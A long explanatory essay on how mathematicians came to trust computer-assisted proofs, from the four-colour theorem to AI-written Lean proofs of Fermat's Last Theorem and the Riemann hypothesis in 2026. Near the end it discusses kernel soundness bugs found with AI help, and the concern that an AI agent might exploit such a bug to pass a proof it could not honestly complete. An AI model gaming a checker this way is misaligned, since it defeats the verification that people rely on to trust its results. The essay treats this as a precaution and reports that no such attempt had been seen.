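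The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, appointed twelve referees. After years of work, their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported in 2003 that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but had not been able to check all the computer calculations. One of the journal's editors told Hales that the referees could not certify the proof and never would, because they had run out of energy. The journal published the mathematical argument anyway in 2005.

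The 99% was not calculated. The referees had looked hard and found no fatal error, but nobody could say how much of the remaining doubt concerned the text and how much concerned the code. More refereeing of the same kind was unlikely to help, because the people best qualified to do it had given up.

### Proving that the program is right

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, had suggested another way in his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986). He thought a more convincing proof of the four-colour theorem required "more use of the computer". He proposed a single run of a program and a proof that the theorem is true if the program answers yes. A proof checker could check that proof.

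Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005 with the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. His paper *Formal Proof* explains that rerunning the old programs could not reveal a programmer's error, the most common cause of "computer" errors. In 2000 he and his colleagues had set out to prove just part of the 1997 code correct. They succeeded, but then had to ask whether their specification of what the code should do was correct. The specification depended on the rest of the mathematical argument, so they decided to formalise all of it.

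The formal proof contains a program, `check_reducible`, that tests a configuration, and a theorem that any configuration the program approves is reducible. Coq checks the theorem once. Each of the 633 configurations then needs only a few lines that tell Coq to run the program and confirm that the answer is "true". For some configurations, this run covers 20 million cases. If a bug had made `check_reducible` approve a configuration that wasn't reducible, the theorem would have been false, and Coq would not have accepted a proof of it.

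The whole proof has about 60,000 lines. In *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier tells readers to study about 230 of them, of which 200 define the real numbers and 30 define maps and colourings. He suggests reading the rest "for insight or even entertainment".

The 30 lines deserve careful reading, because the theorem would be false if countries that touch only at a corner counted as neighbours. Gonthier therefore defines a corner as a point on the edge of at least three regions, and calls two regions adjacent if they share a boundary point that is not a corner. Each region must also be in one piece, because some maps would need more than four colours if a country could have separate parts.

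A reader must still trust the processor, the operating system, the compiler and Coq, but these have all done many other jobs in which faults could come to light. The reader no longer has to trust the special-purpose programs for the four-colour theorem, which only a few people had ever examined.

Wilson writes that the doubters could finally consider the theorem proved. But Gonthier thinks the 1997 proof and Appel and Haken's book had already removed most doubts about whether the theorem was true.

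A similar project, Flyspeck, produced a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which Hales estimates took 20 years of work in total. He started the project in 2003 and finished it with a large team in 2014, and the paper on it appeared in 2017. The team rewrote the original argument to make it easier to formalise and published a list of errors in the 1998 proof, none of which invalidated it. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to check the list of possible arrangements and another, HOL Light, for most of the rest. One group of inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor hours, divided among many separate runs. The trusted base therefore also includes the work people did to transfer a statement from one system to the other and combine the results. That work is short enough for others to inspect, unlike the 3 gigabytes of material that the referees had been unable to check fully.

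### Two hundred terabytes

In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple has a single colour. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, with a² + b² = c². In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that no such colouring exists, in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way, and anyone can check such a colouring triple by triple. The numbers up to 7,825 cannot, and they have 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible colourings, a number with more than 2,300 digits, so no computer could try them all.

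Heule and colleagues used a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a list of yes-or-no conditions. Here the conditions are that no triple is all red or all blue. They divided the problem into a million cases and ran the solver on a supercomputer for about two days. The solver also wrote a certificate of almost 200 terabytes. The previous largest proof was probably 13 gigabytes, according to the University of Texas at Austin. *Longest maths proof would take 10 billion years to read* (2016) estimates that a person would need that long to read the new one.

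A smaller problem shows how such a certificate works. Take the numbers 1 to 5 and forbid any sum a + b = c in which all the numbers have the same colour, where a and b may be equal. No colouring satisfies this, and a certificate for it needs only two lines:

```
1 is blue
contradiction
```

To check the first line, the checker assumes the opposite, that 1 is red, and fills in every colour this forces. Since 1 + 1 = 2, 2 must be blue. Since 2 + 2 = 4, 4 must be red. Then 1 + 3 = 4 forces 3 to be blue, and 1 + 4 = 5 forces 5 to be blue. But 2 + 3 = 5 is now entirely blue, which is forbidden, so the checker accepts the line and adds "1 is blue" to the conditions. For the second line, it starts with 1 blue, and the same steps with the colours exchanged make 2 + 3 = 5 entirely red, so no colouring is left.

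The checker never guesses or searches. If it runs out of forced colours before reaching a contradiction, it rejects the line. Bugs in the solver do no harm, for the same reason that a faulty tactic does none in Lean. In large problems, most lines can pass only because earlier lines have been added to the conditions. The standard format, DRAT, also lets a certificate delete conditions that are no longer needed, and it has another rule for lines that may exclude some solutions but never all of them.

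A correct certificate proves only that the conditions have no solution. Someone must still check that the conditions express the original problem and that the million cases leave nothing out. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp later proved both in Coq. Their *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* also covers the 1,000,001 formulas that had to be unsatisfiable, one for each case and one to show that the cases are complete.

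In *The Science of Brute Force*, Heule and Kullmann welcome proofs "beyond human understanding". Heule (2017) is less impressed by the record size and says a shorter proof would have been better. He cares that highly trusted programs can check a proof of any size.

### What the certificates revealed about Lam's search

By 2020 two independent searches had found no projective plane of order 10. Bright and colleagues then repeated the search with SAT solvers, which produce certificates. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020) had already covered one of the three patterns, with about a terabyte of certificates generated in 30 hours on a desktop computer. The certificates for the hardest pattern, the one from 1989, took up about 110 terabytes.

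They also found no plane, and they agreed with Lam and his colleagues on the 66 possibilities for the corner. But for 8 of the 45 remaining cases, they counted a different number of ways to fill in the next block.

| Case | Lam and colleagues, 1989 | Bright and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7,397 | 7,059 |
| 12 | 10,966 | 10,635 |
| 16 | 5,958 | 8,040 |
| 23 | 8,033 | 7,971 |
| 39 | 1,010 | 505 |
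| 56 | 1,554 | 794 |
| 58 | 4,329 | 4,188 |
| 66 | 662 | 168 |

Seven of the old counts are too high. That would be harmless if the program had examined some possibilities more than once, and in case 39 the old count is exactly double the new one. The error in case 16 is more worrying because the old count is too low by 2,082, about a quarter of the correct number, so the search may have missed possibilities that could have led to a plane. This undercount isn't apparent from the totals, which were 639,624 in 1989 and 639,075 in 2020, because the errors nearly cancel.

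Roy's total from 2011 matches neither. Nobody can find out what went wrong, because the code and data of both earlier searches are gone. All three searches reached the same conclusion, but at least two of them had a wrong intermediate count. When two searches both find nothing, their agreement is thus weaker evidence than it seems, because a search that misses things is also likely to find nothing.

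The new counts have better support. When Bright and colleagues discarded a possibility as a rearranged copy of another, they recorded the rearrangement, so a reader can confirm it without trusting the program that found it. They also ran a second check that listed all 56,157,420 possibilities, including the copies.

Finding the main certificates took about 17,000 hours of processor time, and checking them took about 33,000. Unlike the factor 83 in section 1's example, these certificates save the user no work, but they let a reader trust a simple checker instead of a complicated search. Bright and colleagues do not call the result a formal proof. It still depends on a theorem from the 1970s that nobody has formalised, and on unverified scripts that turn the geometry into conditions for the solver.

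### Is it still mathematics?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematical knowledge is. In his account, a traditional proof convinces mathematicians, a person can survey it from beginning to end, and it can in principle be written as a formal proof. No person could survey all of Appel and Haken's proof. Mathematicians believed the computer's part only because experience had taught them that carefully written programs on working machines give true answers, just as it had taught them that thermometers work. If they knew the theorem at all, their knowledge was partly empirical.

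Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary genius on Mars. Simon's colleagues confirm many of his results, come to trust him, and accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same logical form, although there was better evidence for trusting computers.

The philosophers Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in 1980 that computers had not made mathematics empirical, because it had always been so to some extent. Anyone who adds a long column of figures on paper relies on their eyes and attention. Kempe's readers relied on theirs too, and the error in his proof went unnoticed for eleven years.

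Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, defend the opposite reply, which they take from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Suppose a mathematician uses a lemma she proved yesterday. She relies on her memory, which may be wrong, but "my memory is reliable" is not a premise of her proof. The theorem follows from the reasoning she remembers. In the same way, Appel and Haken's computer carried out reasoning they understood. They could in principle have said, at any moment, which configuration it was testing and how. Duede and Davey call such a process *mathematically transparent* and hold that its output can give purely rational knowledge, as long as there is no reason to think the machine has failed.

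A neural network is not transparent in this sense. If a network that had never made a mistake declared all the configurations reducible, Duede and Davey would count this as strong evidence but not as mathematical knowledge. They say the same of a human genius whose explanations nobody can follow, and this would apply to Simon. But if the network writes out a full proof and a transparent checker verifies it, people know that a correct proof exists, even though they understand neither the network nor the proof.

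Lam's search is a hard test for this view. Lam and his colleagues understood what their program was supposed to do as well as Appel and Haken understood theirs, and some of its counts were still wrong. Duede and Davey can answer that the Cray's memory errors were a reason for doubt, which removes the entitlement to trust the search. That answer does not cover a bug that nobody suspects. People can know what a transparent program is meant to do and still be wrong about whether it does it. A checker has the advantage of being smaller and having many other users who might notice a fault.

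The checker also does not establish whether the statement is the right one. For example, Duede and Davey correctly say in the 2024 version of their paper that the computer tested whether configurations were reducible, but in a later version they describe the task as checking that each one can be coloured with four colours. A program could do that correctly for every configuration on the list without proving anything about larger maps.

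In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a published proof is a candidate for acceptance. Colleagues hear about it, look for gaps, find simpler versions and use the theorem in their own work, and they come to trust it if it survives. The three were arguing against formal proofs about software, which they expected to be too long and dull for anyone to read or discuss. Without this social process, they thought, such proofs could never earn the trust that theorems do.

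The 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem fits their account well. It was simpler than the first, other people reprogrammed it, and Fowler extended it to settle a related conjecture. In *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), Lipton praises Appel and Haken for believing in an approach that most researchers had dismissed. The later cases fit less well. Few people have chosen to read 60,000 lines of Coq, and nobody can read 200 terabytes, but mathematicians accept both results. A social process still took place, though much of it concerned the checkers. Many people had used Coq for other work, argued about its logic and found its faults, so mathematicians could rely on that experience when Coq checked a new theorem.

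### Four theorems that held up

The four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture, the result on planes of order 10 and the one on Pythagorean triples all still stand, but that is weak evidence about computer proofs in general. Even if they were a random sample, four successes out of four would be compatible with a failure rate of just over 50%, since 0.48⁴ is more than 5%. They are not a random sample, because famous problems attract people who will spend a year on a new proof or 20 working years on a formal one, while a computer calculation in a little-known paper may never be rechecked.

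The cases are more informative about where errors occur. Schmidt found errors in work done by hand, and Shimamoto's test exposed one in a list that an expert had trusted. The errors in Lam's counts went unnoticed for three decades because the conclusion was correct, and were found only when somebody produced counts that others could check.

It is harder to say what persuaded mathematicians, because nobody surveyed them and much of the story comes from people who built the later proofs and had reason to stress the weaknesses of the earlier ones. The order of events suggests that acceptance did not depend on formal checking. By Gonthier's own account, most doubts about the four-colour theorem had gone before he began, and the *Annals* published Hales's argument nine years before Flyspeck was complete. In both cases, the formal proof mainly convinced people who already believed the theorem that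 they no longer had to rely on the code in the original proof.

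## How AI-written proofs were accepted in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a theorem mathematicians had accepted for three decades. In November one of the company's mathematicians released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This time mathematicians had no earlier proof to rely on and no readable version of the new one to referee.

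### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when a question from one reviewer revealed a serious gap in the argument. Wiles needed about a year to close it, with help from Richard Taylor, a former student, and published the corrected proof in 1995.

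Mathematicians expected a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. Buzzard had £1 million over five years for a project to reduce the theorem only to results known by the 1980s, as he recalls in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote a complete formal proof between 7 and 17 August 2026. Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel on a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a tree of statements with the final theorem at the top. An agent could prove a statement by assuming others further down the tree, which then needed proofs of their own. The finished tree has 29,511 theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally suggested what to do next.

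The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case the reviewer had only argued about. These reviews saved effort, but the final theorem didn't depend on them, because if the mistake had gone unnoticed, the agents would just have wasted time on a lemma they could never prove.

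A "proved" mark on Prove2Me was not enough to establish the theorem, because the platform checks each proof separately and assumes that the statements the proof builds on are true. If one agent had proved A from B and another had proved B from A, both proofs would have passed, but neither A nor B would have been established. When the last gap closed, a Claude agent therefore described the theorem as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Anthropic's team recompiled all the theorems outside the platform the next morning and built them as a single project the day after. They set the build to fail if the final theorem used any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. Then they ran the `comparator` tool and nanoda, an independent version of Lean's kernel.

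### Buzzard's refusal

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines. He put them in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. His computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile them. He recounts on Xena that he told the company he could not make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled there, taking nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib, and passed `comparator`.

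Buzzard could test the proof without reading it or learning how the agents had divided up the work. He insisted on running the test himself rather than taking Anthropic's word for the result. He had to borrow a machine from Anthropic to do so, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the test on the published files.

Buzzard says he learned essentially nothing about the mathematics from the result, because he was already 99.9% sure of Wiles's proof. He thinks most number theorists were completely sure. That prior confidence also makes the case a weak test of the method. If a bug had let a faulty proof through, the theorem would still have been true, and nobody would have had much reason to look for the fault.

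The proof also reads poorly. Roughly two in five theorem statements repeat another word for word, according to Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic published. Several famous results appear in restricted versions, and the project's documentation warns people not to cite them as the general theorems. Buzzard is continuing with his own project, partly because he promised a document in which people can explore the modern proof.

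### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to the complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, a known formula closely approximates the number of primes up to any given number.

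On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), he released it only as Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics himself, so a referee could not have counted on him to answer a hard question like the one Wiles's reviewer asked.

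Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly one written by AI. Is the formal statement the intended one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel? On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in Alpöge's favour and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

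### Is the statement right?

Alpöge did not have to write his own statement of the hypothesis, because Mathlib already had one. It consists of a name and a single line of conditions, which read as follows from left to right:

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=` | The name stands for this proposition, which can be true or false: |
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | for every complex number s, |
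| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if the zeta function is 0 at s, |
| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `(_ : s ≠ 1),` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

Two details in the definition come from Lean's conventions. The natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so the definition uses n + 1 to make the list of trivial zeros begin at −2. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a conventional value there and the definition excludes 1.

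The communities report that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the Lean statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Someone could still have altered the copy of Mathlib used for the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by comparing all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones, byte for byte.

The release also proves four related theorems, including the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions that resemble zeta. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. One defines the four extra statements, and the other derives all five theorems from results in the remaining files. The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone who wants to rely on the other four theorems must read their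 definitions too. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) links to an explanation of them.

### Does the code compile, and is the proof valid?

Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his tests on the day of the release. He found that the five theorems use only the three standard axioms, so the proof contains no gap marked `sorry` and no extra assumption. The log also has these results:

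| Test | Result | Finished on 20 November (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules (files) | no errors | 16:43 |
| Run every module through Lean's kernel again | all accepted | about 18:17 |
| Check the exported proof with nanoda | accepted | 19:05 |
| Check the exported proof with con-leche | accepted | 21:19 |
| Check every module with lean4lean | all accepted | about 21:55 |

The last three programs are independent kernels. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64.

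By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The Lean Language Reference warns that compiling a Lean file can run any program its author has put there, including one that interferes with the checking tools. Checking the exported proof doesn't carry this risk, because the export is 62 gigabytes of plain data with nothing to execute. If hidden code had tampered with this data while Lean was producing it, the altered proof would still have had to satisfy every kernel.

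Some of Sutherland's runs failed at first. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's step limit and passed only after he raised it. Older versions of con-leche and another checker, con-ron, could not check the proof because it contains a type of definition they did not support. Those runs neither found an error nor confirmed the proof, so the result that counted came from the newer version of con-leche.

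Lean's official kernel was still checking the export when Sutherland updated the log at 22:05. The next day, the communities listed the kernel among the checkers they had used, along with con-leche, con-ron and several third-party programs written in different programming languages. Con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound.

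### What `comparator` guarantees

A kernel can confirm that a file proves a theorem without confirming that the theorem is Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Reading the theorem's name and text isn't enough to check this, because an author can change what notation means in Lean. Community members therefore wrote the *challenge*, a trusted file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. The `comparator` tool needs this file to check that every definition used in the statement is the same there and in the submitted proof.

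Lean's *Comparator* sets out what follows if a theorem passes. It has the same statement as the challenge, it uses no axioms beyond those the user has allowed, and the kernel accepts its proof. The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- The user can trust the challenge file, the files it imports and the settings for building it.
- The user has not already compiled the submitted proof or other suspect files, which could have altered the challenge.
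- The sandbox works, and the user runs the tool without administrator rights.
- The export tool is installed in a compatible version, and the kernel is correct. If the user adds more kernels, only one of them has to be correct.

The operating system and the hardware are part of the trusted base as well.

The tool offers less protection when a challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose a challenge reads "the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to ___", and its author wants "true" or "false". A solver could write "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank and prove the equivalence in one line. The tool would accept this, so its developers tell users to have such answers checked again, possibly by a person. The challenge for Alpöge's proof consisted of complete statements, with no definitions left for the solver to fill in.

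The communities also used a tool built into con-leche to compare the statements. The tool's matching code is independent of `comparator`, so a mistake in either program would probably have shown up as a disagreement. Both programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's statement.

### The same theorems in 76,000 lines

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, which is less than half a percent of the original length and not much longer than Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines.

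Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, reported the next day that the compact edition had passed all his checks. Its 794 modules compiled, the theorems used only the standard axioms, and all six kernels accepted the proof in a five-hour `comparator` run. He could not use the sandbox on the university's computers, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on.

Because the statements had not changed, nobody had to compare the two proofs to see what Sernau had cut. With a shortened proof in ordinary prose, a referee would have had to check whether each cut removed something necessary. The short version is much easier to study, but it is not an independent proof, since Sernau started from the first.

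### Five years and one day

Referees spent about five years on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and could not certify it. Volunteers reached a firmer conclusion about Alpöge's proof, which is far longer, in about a day.

The comparison is a little unfair to the referees. They had no formal proof to check, because Flyspeck didn't finish one until 2014. Claude had already done the equivalent work when Alpöge released his proof, so the single day covers only the checking. The volunteers also relied on Mathlib and several kernels that other people had built.

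Readers can sometimes judge a prose proof quickly too. According to Torres, a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo also appeared on 20 November, and readers using AI reported problems in it within hours. One error can be enough to reject a proof, but accepting one requires ruling out errors throughout. Proof-assistant kernels now do this checking for formal proofs.

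### What people still had to do

People did less for the Riemann hypothesis than the referees did for Kepler, but some of their work was essential:

- Mathematicians wrote Mathlib's definitions and vetted the statement of the hypothesis.
- Programmers wrote the kernels and comparison tools. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes creating con-leche during a summer of partial leave, after AI models had become good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel.
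- Community members wrote the challenge file and found large computers to run the tests on.
- Sutherland and others dealt with the runs that failed, and had to work out whether the proof or the checker was at fault.
- The communities decided that the tests were sufficient and took public responsibility for the verdict.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Claude helped to test a proof that it had helped to write. Having to rely on Claude's reports would be a serious weakness, but Sutherland published the exported proof, the logs and the commands, so anyone with a 64-thread machine and about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche check in under four minutes.

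Most mathematicians will never do this. A week before Alpöge's release, Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argued in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a claim because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority. Friedman believes such claims, but would not say he knows they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. By that standard, mathematicians also rely on authority for most of the published theorems they use. They cannot easily repeat a journal referee's work, but dozens of people recompiled Alpöge's code within a day.

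None of these checks depended on how Claude had found the argument. Alpöge published a rough timeline of the discovery, compiled by Claude, but the kernels checked only the finished proof. Anthropic released excerpts from Claude's reasoning on Fermat's Last Theorem without verifying their mathematical claims. Mistakes in those excerpts would not affect the theorem.

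## How a proof can pass the checker and still mislead

In July 2026, bugs in two Lean kernels led them to accept an invalid proof that a famous conjecture was false. In October, OpenAI released Lean code with many of its new mathematics papers. No kernel malfunctioned this time, but some of the code proved a different theorem from the one the paper announced. The words "checked in Lean" could have misled readers in both cases. Programmers can fix a faulty kernel, but a wrong theorem statement will pass even a correct one, so someone who understands the mathematics has to read the statement.

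### A summer of bug hunts

A *soundness bug* lets a checker accept a false statement. One such bug can be enough to make every statement provable, because a contradiction such as 0 = 1 gives a very short proof of anything, including the Riemann hypothesis.

Breitner recalls that for many years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean. This changed in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them in Lean and other proof assistants. A researcher working with Claude found seven ways to prove a false theorem in Rocq, the system Gonthier used for the four-colour theorem. Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. According to Lean's release notes (2026), only hostile code running in the same process as the kernel could use this bug, and such code could already cheat in cruder ways. The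 bug did not affect the `comparator` tool.

Software around the kernel can mislead users too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean displaying blue ticks beside a nonsensical proof. The security firm had found a fault in a text-handling routine while trying out an AI code-review tool. The kernel's rules were fine, but a user who looked only at the ticks would not have known anything was wrong.

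A newly discovered bug in the kernel casts little doubt on older proofs, because it affects only those that happen to rely on it. Anyone who is worried can recheck an old proof with the repaired kernel.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lothar Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and extensive testing has found no exception.

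On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with the help of AI. It had no gaps marked `sorry`, and it passed both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, the main independent kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

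Two unrelated bugs had let the disproof through. The official kernel skipped a check on one unusual kind of definition. Nanoda made that check but omitted a different one, so the disproof passed both programs. The nanoda bug was already public, and nanoda's developer had fixed it about a week earlier, but the disproof was checked with an older copy. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

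Suppose that two kernels each wrongly accept one bad proof in a million. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept about one bad proof in a trillion. That estimate works for accidental errors, but not when someone is deliberately searching for a bad proof that both kernels accept. Adding more kernels can also help less than expected, because they may share bugs. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developer had ported that part of the code.

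Release notes from Lean (2026) confirm that the `comparator` tool didn't stop the Collatz bug either when it ran only the official kernel. Later notes from Lean describe more soundness bugs that survive even when a user exports the proof as plain data, and that only an additional checker such as nanoda would stop. The public website that runs `comparator` now uses nanoda by default.

### Does a second checker help?

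On 30 July Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, used the affair to question Lean's practice of storing every proof in full so that other programs can recheck it, which takes a lot of memory. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car that turns out not to work when the first one breaks down.

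Paulson also thinks that storing full proofs contributes to soundness bugs, because the systems that do it tend to have large kernels. In Lean, the rules for recursive data structures are part of the kernel. In Isabelle and HOL Light, people derive these rules from a few simple axioms. This is tedious, but it happens outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot lead to a false theorem. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though far fewer than some other systems.

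De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, contains evidence against the first objection. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more bugs. Nanoda caught all of them, so a user who had run both kernels would have been safe.

Paulson could reply that a deliberate search turned up these mistakes, and that nanoda did not expose a false theorem that anyone had believed. His statement about the past may well be correct, but it is weak evidence about the value of a second checker, because hardly anyone before 2026 was trying to fool a kernel and there was little to catch. Nanoda's record against Selsam's findings is a better test, although the report comes from Lean's chief architect and covers a single search.

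The evidence supports Paulson's view on the size of kernels. The Collatz bug was in the code for an elaborate built-in feature of the sort he would keep out. Some of Lean's developers have since moved closer to his view. In August, Breitner announced a tool that rebuilds all of Lean's inductive types (definitions that generate objects step by step) from five very basic ones. De Moura reports that another developer, Arthur Adjedj, is working on simpler kernels.

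### Kernels with proofs of their own

No number of tests can show that a kernel has no bugs, so Breitner wanted one that came with a guarantee. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda to produce a justification for each step in a small system of set theory, so that each verdict would come with a certificate. After a few weeks the modified program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

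Claude wrote Breitner's next kernel, con-leche, under his close supervision, along with a proof that everything the kernel accepts has a *model* in set theory. This means that one can interpret all the accepted statements as true statements about sets. A contradiction cannot be true, so con-leche cannot accept one as long as set theory is free of contradictions. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. The guarantee does not slow con-leche down. By de Moura's figures, it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds.

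The guarantee still depends on the assumption that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians already rely on set theory. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets.

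A more practical worry is that the compiler, the program that turns con-leche's source code into instructions for the processor, could produce a faulty kernel, because the proof covers only the source code. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug could let a false proof through both kernels only if two unrelated compilers had the same mistake, or different mistakes with the same effect.

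The argument is also circular, because doubts about the official Lean kernel were the reason for writing con-leche, and that same kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. In principle, a kernel bug could have let a faulty consistency proof through. But the proof is an ordinary Lean proof, so people can also check it with nanoda and the other kernels.

Much of this work was a precaution. As AI agents wrote ever longer Lean proofs, some people wondered whether an agent might look for a kernel bug to exploit when the honest proof was hard. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an agent try this unless someone had explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. He is in a good position to know, though a successful exploit would be hard to notice. It would still be easier to discover later than a forged laboratory notebook,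 because the proof remains available and people can recheck it with each new kernel.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

None of these kernels can check whether a statement means what its author intended. In his November guide on Xena, Buzzard gives the example of a short Lean definition named `FermatsLastTheorem`. It defines the theorem as the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. Lean compiles the definition, but the claim is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The author forgot to require that a, b and c be positive.

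This slip would do little damage, since nobody could prove the statement. At worst, somebody would prove its negation in one line and mistakenly conclude that Wiles was wrong. A mistake that leaves the statement true is more dangerous. If the author had added the missing condition but written `n = 4` instead of `n ≥ 3`, the theorem would still be named `FermatsLastTheorem` and the kernel would accept a proof, but the proof would cover only the one case that Fermat himself settled in the seventeenth century.

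OpenAI's papers of October 2026 include cases of code that proves less than a reader might expect. The papers address 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Buzzard looked at the 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary already an impressive achievement.

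OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, and it warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). Buzzard suspects that the company published before some of the formalisations were finished. He has no reason to think that the other theorems would fail his tests, but nobody had yet run the tests on many of them.

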